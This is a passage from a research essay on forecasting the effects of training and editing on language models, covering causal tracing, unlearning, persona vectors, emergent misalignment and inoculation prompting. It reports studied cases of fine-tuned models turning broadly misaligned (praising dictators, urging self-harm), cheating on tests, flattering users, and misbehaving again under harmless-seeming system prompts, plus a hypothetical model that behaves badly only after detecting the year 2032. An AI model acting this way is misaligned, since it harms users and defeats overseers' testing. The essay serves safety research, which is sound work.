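Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

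They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained ($R^2$). Layer choice alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

This comparison left little room for tracing to improve the prediction. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so once the regression included the layer, there was hardly anything left to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of its best results came from a task with no practical use, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer to a noised prompt,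 exactly as in tracing. Even on that task, always picking an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where a fact passes through the network during a run, but editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. They still see some value in tracing, since it helped reveal that early and middle MLPs matter for recalling facts. They tested only short English prompts about simple facts, on models no larger than GPT-J.

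A researcher who used causal tracing to predict whether ROME would work at layer 6 would have correctly predicted that it would, but for the wrong reason. She would also have advised against editing layer 6 for facts that tracing located at layer 18, even though most of those edits would have succeeded.

### Does location matter for removing knowledge?

A rewrite score measures only whether the model now gives the new answer. Someone removing dangerous knowledge also needs it to stay removed, and where they edit the model might matter more for that. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing finds the wrong components. Because tracing measures effects on the output, it tends to pick out the components that turn a fact into an answer rather than those that look the fact up. The model could therefore still retrieve the fact by another route after the edit.

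They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same edits in the layers identified by tracing and in the whole network.

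Edits based on tracing often did no better than edits to the whole network, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' findings. Edits to the lookup layers lasted better. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, up to 63% of the remaining facts came back after tracing-based edits, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. The lookup edits also carried over to multiple-choice questions, while the other edits mostly did not. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers changed the answer for every athlete in a sport, and the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks. Still, this is decent evidence that understanding a mechanism can help if the edit targets the right part of it.

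In these experiments nobody knew for certain where the facts were. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by putting facts in a known place. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors (the rows of weights thought to hold the content of facts) to change. Then they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. With four removal methods, changing the same vectors was no better than changing different ones at removing the targeted facts while keeping the rest. None of the differences was close to statistical significance.

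*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers trained models on the personal details of invented people and let each group's details affect only its own 5% of most of the model's weights. When they gave a simple removal method the list of weights to change, it erased email addresses about as well as the best existing method and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Fewer of the erased addresses also came back after further fine-tuning on other people's details. The existing methods barely targeted the right weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of them scored 0.515 in the main test, compared with 0.915 for the method that had the list.

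These results may be compatible, since Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the facts came back after more training. But Boglioni and colleagues compared their informed method with quite different algorithms. Their main comparison leaves out the control that Lee and colleagues used, which was to run the same algorithm on randomly chosen weights. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best existing method was also just as resistant as the informed one. Location probably affects how long a removal lasts, but I wouldn't use it as a forecast, because nobody has the list of relevant weights for an ordinary model.

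### Measuring a trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises research, done in its fellowship programme, on why fine-tuning sometimes changes a chatbot's character. The researchers looked for directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up.

The procedure needs only the name of a trait and a description in ordinary language. An automated pipeline writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the model answers both. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the remaining steps in their version. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that clearly show the intended behaviour. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens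 of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for answers that show its opposite. To check the vector, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. With the evil vector added, the model starts to write about unethical acts.

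To forecast what a fine-tuning dataset will do, researchers compare its answers with the ones the model would have given anyway. Suppose the dataset has $n$ prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, and the model's own answer to each prompt is $y'_i$. If $a(x, y)$ is the average activation over an answer, the projection difference is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i) \,\big] \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

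The dot product with $v/\lVert v \rVert$ measures how much of the difference lies along the trait's direction. A positive result means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so fine-tuning should push the model towards the trait.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose sycophantic answers have an average activation of (5, 3) and the opposite kind (2, −1). The persona vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). Here are three invented datasets:

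| Dataset | Training answers | Model's own answers | Difference | $\Delta P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| B | (5, −2) | (1, 1) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| C | (4, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Dataset A should make the model more sycophantic. Dataset B differs more from the model's own answers than A does, but the difference is at right angles to the sycophancy direction, so B should not change sycophancy. The answers in C are as flattering as those in A, but the model already flatters people on these prompts, so training on C should have little effect. The projection differences only rank the datasets. Predicting how much sycophancy a difference of 2.6 would produce requires fine-tuning on several datasets and measuring how much the trait changes for a given projection difference.

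### How well it predicted

The researchers tested this on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built datasets that bring out unwanted traits, some in unexpected ways. One contained only wrong answers to mathematics problems, and training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that projection difference did "a good job" of predicting which datasets would induce which traits. After training, changes in behaviour also correlated strongly with how far the model's activations had moved along the persona vectors.

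The results on ordinary conversations are more persuasive than those on datasets built to cause a trait, which are a fairly easy test. The researchers ranked samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats with language models, by projection difference. They then fine-tuned models on high-difference, low-difference or randomly chosen samples. The high-difference samples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low-difference samples typically produced less. This still held after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples would have been hard to spot by reading, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high on sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which scored high on making things up.

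The same vectors led to a counterintuitive prediction about training. If researchers add the evil vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning, the model can fit bad data without becoming evil, because the vector already supplies the shift that training would otherwise produce. Anthropic found that this kept models well behaved when they were trained on data that would otherwise have made them behave badly, with little or no loss of general ability.

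*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test of the more natural idea of pushing a model away from a bad direction while it trains. This raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. The experiment used a 7-billion-weight model with one training run per condition, so the result could be a fluke. But it fits Anthropic's explanation, since training would have to compensate for the push by moving the weights further towards the trait.

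### Other forecasts from activations

Projection difference describes a whole dataset or a training sample. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, instead tried to predict which questions a model would answer harmfully after narrow fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned model may answer one question harmlessly almost every time and another harmfully quite often, and an average across questions doesn't show this difference.

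The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice or insecure code. A language model then scored the answers to each test question from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). To predict these scores, the researchers ran each question alone through the models as they were before this fine-tuning and measured the strength of the activations along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions not used to fit it. When they shuffled the scores, it explained none of the variation. On 1,414 everyday questions, the best version had a typical error of 19.7 points, compared with 26.5 for always predicting the average score.

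This is a real signal, but it can't yet replace a training run, because the regression learns from the scores of a model that has already been fine-tuned. It predicts the same model's scores on other questions, which could save a developer some testing. Zhang and colleagues also point out that different training data affect different questions, so a regression fitted to one dataset may not work for another. All their models came from one family, and they used only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

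*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a way to predict, without a training run, whether fine-tuning on a dataset will produce unwanted behaviour. The method averages the activations that the dataset produces in the original model, adds this average to the model's activations on test questions, and checks whether the behaviour appears. It assumes that fine-tuning on the data has roughly the same effect as adding the average. That assumption is a claim about mechanism, so researchers have to compare the method's predictions with the behaviour of models fine-tuned on the data.

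Measuring a trait would be more useful if the result stayed valid as the model developed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and they could still steer the finished chatbot. The evil vector reached its full effect early, but the humour vector was barely usable by the end of pre-training. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

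So training a chatbot seems to adjust traits that the base model already represents, which is encouraging for early measurement. But the directions change during training, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering also tests whether a vector can cause a trait, and a vector that passes might still rank datasets poorly. Projection differences from an early checkpoint therefore may not predict as well as those from the model that developers are about to fine-tune.

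### Why one forecast worked and the other didn't

Causal tracing is a careful experiment that shows that restoring certain activations brings back an answer, but it was a mistake to infer that editing the same layers would work best. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts, where both pointed to the early layers. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact and found no connection.

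Projection difference also has a causal explanation, which is that training pulls the model towards the data along the trait's direction. But the case for using the measure doesn't depend on that explanation, because researchers computed it for many training datasets, trained models on them and found that it predicted the results. Even if the explanation were wrong, the correlation would still hold for models and data like the ones they tested.

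The correlation gives some reason to hope that forecasts will work for other models and data, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 finding by Drake and Eberstadt about a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning moved the model along a misaligned persona direction, but full fine-tuning on identical data did not. A forecast that worked for one training method could therefore fail for the other. Some traits may also be hard to measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure gave no usable direction, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes supplied one.

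A developer who wants to rely on projection difference should therefore test it in her own setting by fine-tuning on a few datasets with high and low values and checking whether the trait changes as predicted. If it does, she can screen the remaining datasets without training on them. She should also compare it with the simplest alternative, because tracing looked informative until Hase and colleagues compared it with the choice of layer. For projection difference, the obvious alternative is to have a language model read the data and flag bad examples. The test on real chats is the best evidence that projection difference adds something, because the measurement still separated harmful from harmless samples after a language model had flagged bad examples.

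## Fine-tuning results that plausible reasoning missed

Before researchers developed persona vectors, they had discovered by accident that narrow fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on every topic. Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Later in 2025, researchers found that asking the model to misbehave during training largely prevents the change, although it sounds like a way to make it worse. Someone judging by plausibility alone would probably have predicted both results wrongly.

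### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model also told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity.

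Someone screening from mechanism would have started from the rule that fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable. These answers were all code, so the obvious forecast was that the model would write insecure code. A well-read researcher might also have predicted that it would refuse fewer harmful requests, because earlier work had shown that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Neither forecast gives any reason to expect the model to praise dictators.

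In the original result, 20% of answers to eight questions were misaligned, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group chose those questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

The most informative part of the study was a control that kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code was nearly identical in both datasets, so the misalignment depended on the apparent purpose of writing it as well as on the code itself.

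Before publishing, Betley's group also asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the respondents found the real ones very surprising. This suggests that the result was hard to foresee, but it doesn't show much about how well researchers forecast in general. The respondents rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate how often they would be right. People also tend to run such surveys when they have a striking result, which makes the respondents look worse at forecasting than they would on a random sample of experiments.

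### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. In their test, models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

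GPT-4o became misaligned again, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Three other open models showed a significant effect in only one run.

The result depends heavily on the training data, so we can't conclude from it that emergent misalignment is rare. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on the same test. This may be partly because the test asks about harm and safety, which are closer to medicine than to programming.

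Training on harmless data can also produce the effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that 5.88% of coherent responses were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Some of the measured effect may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training examples strongly affected how easily a model became misaligned or recovered.

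### Three explanations and what they predict

Researchers have since proposed many explanations, and three of them make usefully different predictions:

| Explanation | Why bad behaviour spreads | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared persona | The data suggest a reckless or malicious author, and the model represents such authors in much the same way on every topic | Removing that representation stops the spread, whichever dataset caused it |
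| Proximity | Training also changes answers to prompts that the original model represents much like the training prompts | Distant prompts stay fairly harmless, and dissimilar datasets change the model in different directions |
| Overtraining | The model learns the task first, and further updates spill over into other behaviour | Stopping once it has learned the task prevents the spread |

The best evidence for a shared persona comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Its experiments ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four topics, including code. The sets for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

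Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, without any fine-tuning. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The misalignment may therefore have disappeared because the model had learned very little from the bad examples.

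The same study also failed to reproduce the control result that motivates this explanation. If the model infers bad intent from the data, the educational version should have done less harm than the insecure code. But between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared in a finer measure, the direction of the first training step, but not in what the model wrote.

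In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports recommendations. They then ranked each copy's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens, by how much each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies.

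Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. For medicine the rate fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and replacing random heads lowered it to 33.5%. The test used only nine prompts. All three datasets consist of bad advice in the same format, so the proximity explanation would also predict shared heads.

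### Advice and code

Datasets in different formats separate the explanations better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lies from the training data in the original model:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(a(x),\, \mu\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average activation for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. For the original models, the correlation was about −0.07. Li and colleagues report results from the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, which overstates the overall effect, though they found the pattern across many layers.

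They then rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into functions that return the advice. Misalignment was lower with the code format than with the advice format, with an average drop of 52.5%. An explanation based only on what the data imply about their author doesn't obviously predict this.

Their most direct test of a shared direction used a 32-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing instead the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the medical-advice model's rate to 15.28%. If both datasets had strengthened the same persona direction, either removal should have lowered the rate.

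This does not necessarily contradict the overlap between code and other topics in the persona study, because the two studies measured different things. The persona study took its directions from the original model, before any harmful training, while Li and colleagues took theirs from the answers of models that were already misaligned. The studies also used different models. Domingues and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet test the competing explanations against each other, because each rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods. A fairer test would be to remove the original model's persona directions while training the same model on code and on advice, and check whether the model still learns each task.

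The overtraining explanation also fits code better than advice. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, at least one checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment, though a small effect could already have been present. With medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task without it.

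Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. They trained models on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the data as well as the others. For advice, learning the task and becoming misaligned seem to be largely the same process.

None of the three explanations covers all the results. Proximity best fits the contrast between code and advice, but it predicts where misalignment will appear and doesn't explain why training on odd musical tastes would cause any.

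### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a method for preventing this kind of spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left the insecure code unchanged but put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then tested the model without the instruction.

Someone judging this method naively from its mechanism would reject it quickly. The bad answers are still in the data, and training still makes them more probable. Worse, the model is now trained to obey an instruction to be evil. One could easily predict that the method would produce a model that is both misaligned and unusually willing to follow malicious requests.

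That reasoning leaves out how strongly each example pushes on the weights. When a model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to that token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities has size

$$1 - p$$

If the model would rarely write a flawed line on its own, the line's probability $p$ might be 0.05 and the push 0.95. If the instruction already makes the line likely, $p$ might be 0.9 and the push 0.1. Tan and colleagues propose essentially this mechanism. The instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure in training to change the model's behaviour in general. Adding a persona vector during fine-tuning plausibly helps for the same reason.

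The first test of the method used a harmless problem. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

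The instruction about malice then greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, Schreiber and Goldstein report a drop from roughly 20% to roughly 3%. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code kept writing it. A placebo instruction, which was about writing code but didn't mention flaws, had no such effect.

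Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) discovered the method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it on four other problems. In one, they trained a model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by returning its expected value. Their instruction asked for code that works only on the provided test case. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It had apparently learned how to write and format code from these examples without learning to cheat. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics task, reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, and toxicity in replies to online posts.

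The argument that inoculation would fail was partly right. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow instructions that asked for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two also complied more often with harmful requests in general. Small changes in wording can also matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". Preliminary results suggest that longer training may weaken the protection.

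Some prompts can still trigger the unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back with system prompts (instructions a developer puts before the conversation), including one that only mentioned code security. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports inoculated GPT-4.1 models that gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts. A developer who tested such a model only with its default settings could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

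Still, rejecting the method without testing it would have been a mistake. In Hill's terms, it was implausible but not incoherent, since nothing known about training ruled it out. The educational control had also suggested the method might work, because there too the researchers kept the bad answers and changed the prompts so that those answers made sense. With an existing dataset, a first test needed only one extra sentence per example and a fine-tuning run.

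### Predictions made before the result

Training a model on tastes that nobody would call evil, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, causes some misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the data. That may be true, but Cox and Wermuth's warning about explanations found afterwards applies here. Tan and colleagues proposed this explanation after finding that the instruction about malice worked on this dataset, so the finding doesn't test it.

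Several tests support the idea that inoculation works by making bad behaviour less surprising. If the idea is right, an instruction that draws out more of the behaviour before training should prevent more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues measured both and found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the original model didn't follow instructions, so none of the prompts drew out any cheating and the measurement couldn't be used to rank them, although some of them worked.

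Tan and colleagues tested the idea by teaching a model invented associations, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" as the only instruction. This suppressed the Spanish about as well as an instruction that named the language. "You are Alice" suppressed the capitals, but less strongly. In a similar experiment with German, an instruction of this kind had no protective effect unless the model had learned the association first.

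They also reasoned that if the educational requests in the original study had acted as an inoculation, a prompt that recalls those requests should bring the misalignment back. When they gave the educational models the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", some answers were misaligned, although the same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT model. The prediction was good because nothing in the prompt asks for bad behaviour and the models had seemed safe without it.

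Tan and colleagues trained a model on number lists written by another model that was told to love owls, and the trained model came to like owls more. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. This fits badly with the idea that the instruction must make a love of owls less surprising to work, since the opposite result would then seem more likely. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to favour the word "owl" itself.

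The other explanations have led to both correct and incorrect predictions. The persona explanation correctly predicted that adding a trait's vector during training would protect the model. A strong version of it also predicted that the model could change along some direction without affecting its loss in ordinary training, but the persona study tested this and found no such direction. The overtraining explanation suggests stopping training early, but doing so didn't prevent broad misalignment from training on medical advice.

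When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a prompt or paraphrased it, the harmfulness of the answers changed a lot, but distance predicted almost none of the change, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. They then fitted a new direction to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts, which gave correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. This direction does predict results on new prompts, but a developer can fit it only after doing the fine-tuning she wanted to screen.

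So the surprise explanation has the best record of advance predictions, although the people who proposed it also ran the tests. A developer can use it to screen inoculation prompts easily, by trying them on the original model and keeping those that produce the unwanted behaviour most often. She can't use it to work out which datasets need inoculating. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned only subtle errors in the code also worked, so she would have needed to notice the flaws but not to foresee that the model would praise dictators. She would probably have seen nothing to inoculate against in a dataset of unpopular musical tastes.

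## Why opaque learned mechanisms limit prediction

The surprise explanation couldn't show which datasets needed inoculating, and many other predictions about training fall short in a similar way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces the problem to how people build these systems: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A sound argument about the training procedure can therefore still be wrong about the trained network, for several different reasons.

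### Different solutions that fit the same data

A tiny version of the image model that recognised fish by the fishermen's fingers shows how training can leave the solution open. Suppose the model has two inputs, $x_1$, which is 1 if the photograph shows a fish, and $x_2$, which is 1 if it shows fingers. Its output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, which should be 1 for a fish and 0 otherwise. In every training photograph, the fish and the fingers appear together or not at all. The loss is then zero whenever

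$$w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since the two inputs are always equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its initial value.

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output for an angler's fish | Output for a fish in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 0.7 |
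| (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 0.3 |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, and the last one uses only fingers. Somebody who knew the data, the loss and the update rule, but not the starting weights, couldn't predict which model training would produce. Real networks are more complicated, but Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar result with CCS. Their probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet some matched the right answers and others matched Alice's.

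More test photographs would help only if some of them showed a fish without fingers. For safety methods, the equivalent test can be hard to create. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers could put a false date in the prompt, but they would have to think of it, and the model might not be fooled. Hilton is concerned more generally that a failure too rare for random tests to find can become much more likely when conditions change. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure.

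### Several explanations of one network

An obvious response is to open up the trained network and see which solution it has learned. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this gives a single answer. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way, for example as

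$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

or as

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

An explanation of a network's behaviour has to include both the algorithm and where in the network it runs. Some researchers first search for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in their network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

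Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To check a match, they change the neurons' values and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed this check perfectly. Each algorithm passed in at least one place, so they couldn't determine from the check which one the network was using.

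The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These are undercounts because the researchers had to skip the denser circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either. A network that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks with many tasks may be less ambiguous. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

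Some of this variety is harmless. People can correctly describe a pocket calculator as adding numbers or as switching transistors. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so nobody should expect a unique one. But differences in level don't account for the result from Méloux and colleagues, who kept both the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found conflicting explanations of what the steps were or where they took place.

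They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem might disappear at larger scales, though they think somebody would have to show why. Until then, passing the usual tests is weak evidence that an explanation will hold under new conditions, because another explanation that passed the same tests could predict a different result under those conditions.

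### Networks that compensate for a removed part

Some proposed safety methods disable part of a network to reduce an unwanted behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the obvious forecast, that disabling a part will remove its measured contribution to the behaviour, can be badly wrong.

Researchers gave a language model with 7 billion weights 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. Then they ablated the layer, replacing its output with one from a different prompt, and measured how far the score fell. In most cases the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

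Later layers were compensating for the removed layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed one point would lower the score by only about 0.3.

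Researchers call this self-repair. An earlier study suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and would therefore encourage backups. But this model was trained without dropout, so the most natural explanation based on the training procedure was wrong.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in individual attention heads, using ordinary pre-training text and several families of models. They found it in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a routine step in which the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller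 number and everything else counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, the score changes by

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) \times \text{score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{change in the head's contribution}$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the score by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, because the 2% change in the divisor adds 0.30 and the head's absence subtracts 0.51.

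Backups can also be hard to find in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the small model GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help supply "Mary". Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

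Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that does nothing in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any measurement of single components in that model. Their method measures each head's importance before and after the three main heads are removed, and ranks heads by the increase. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. But their method requires the researcher to carry out the removal whose effect she wanted to predict.

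Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, are more optimistic. They think that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a component that was active all along. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They weakened these neurons' signal step by step and measured how much other components supported the judgement. Within the normal range of activations, each component's contribution was close to a straight line:

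$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma \lambda$$

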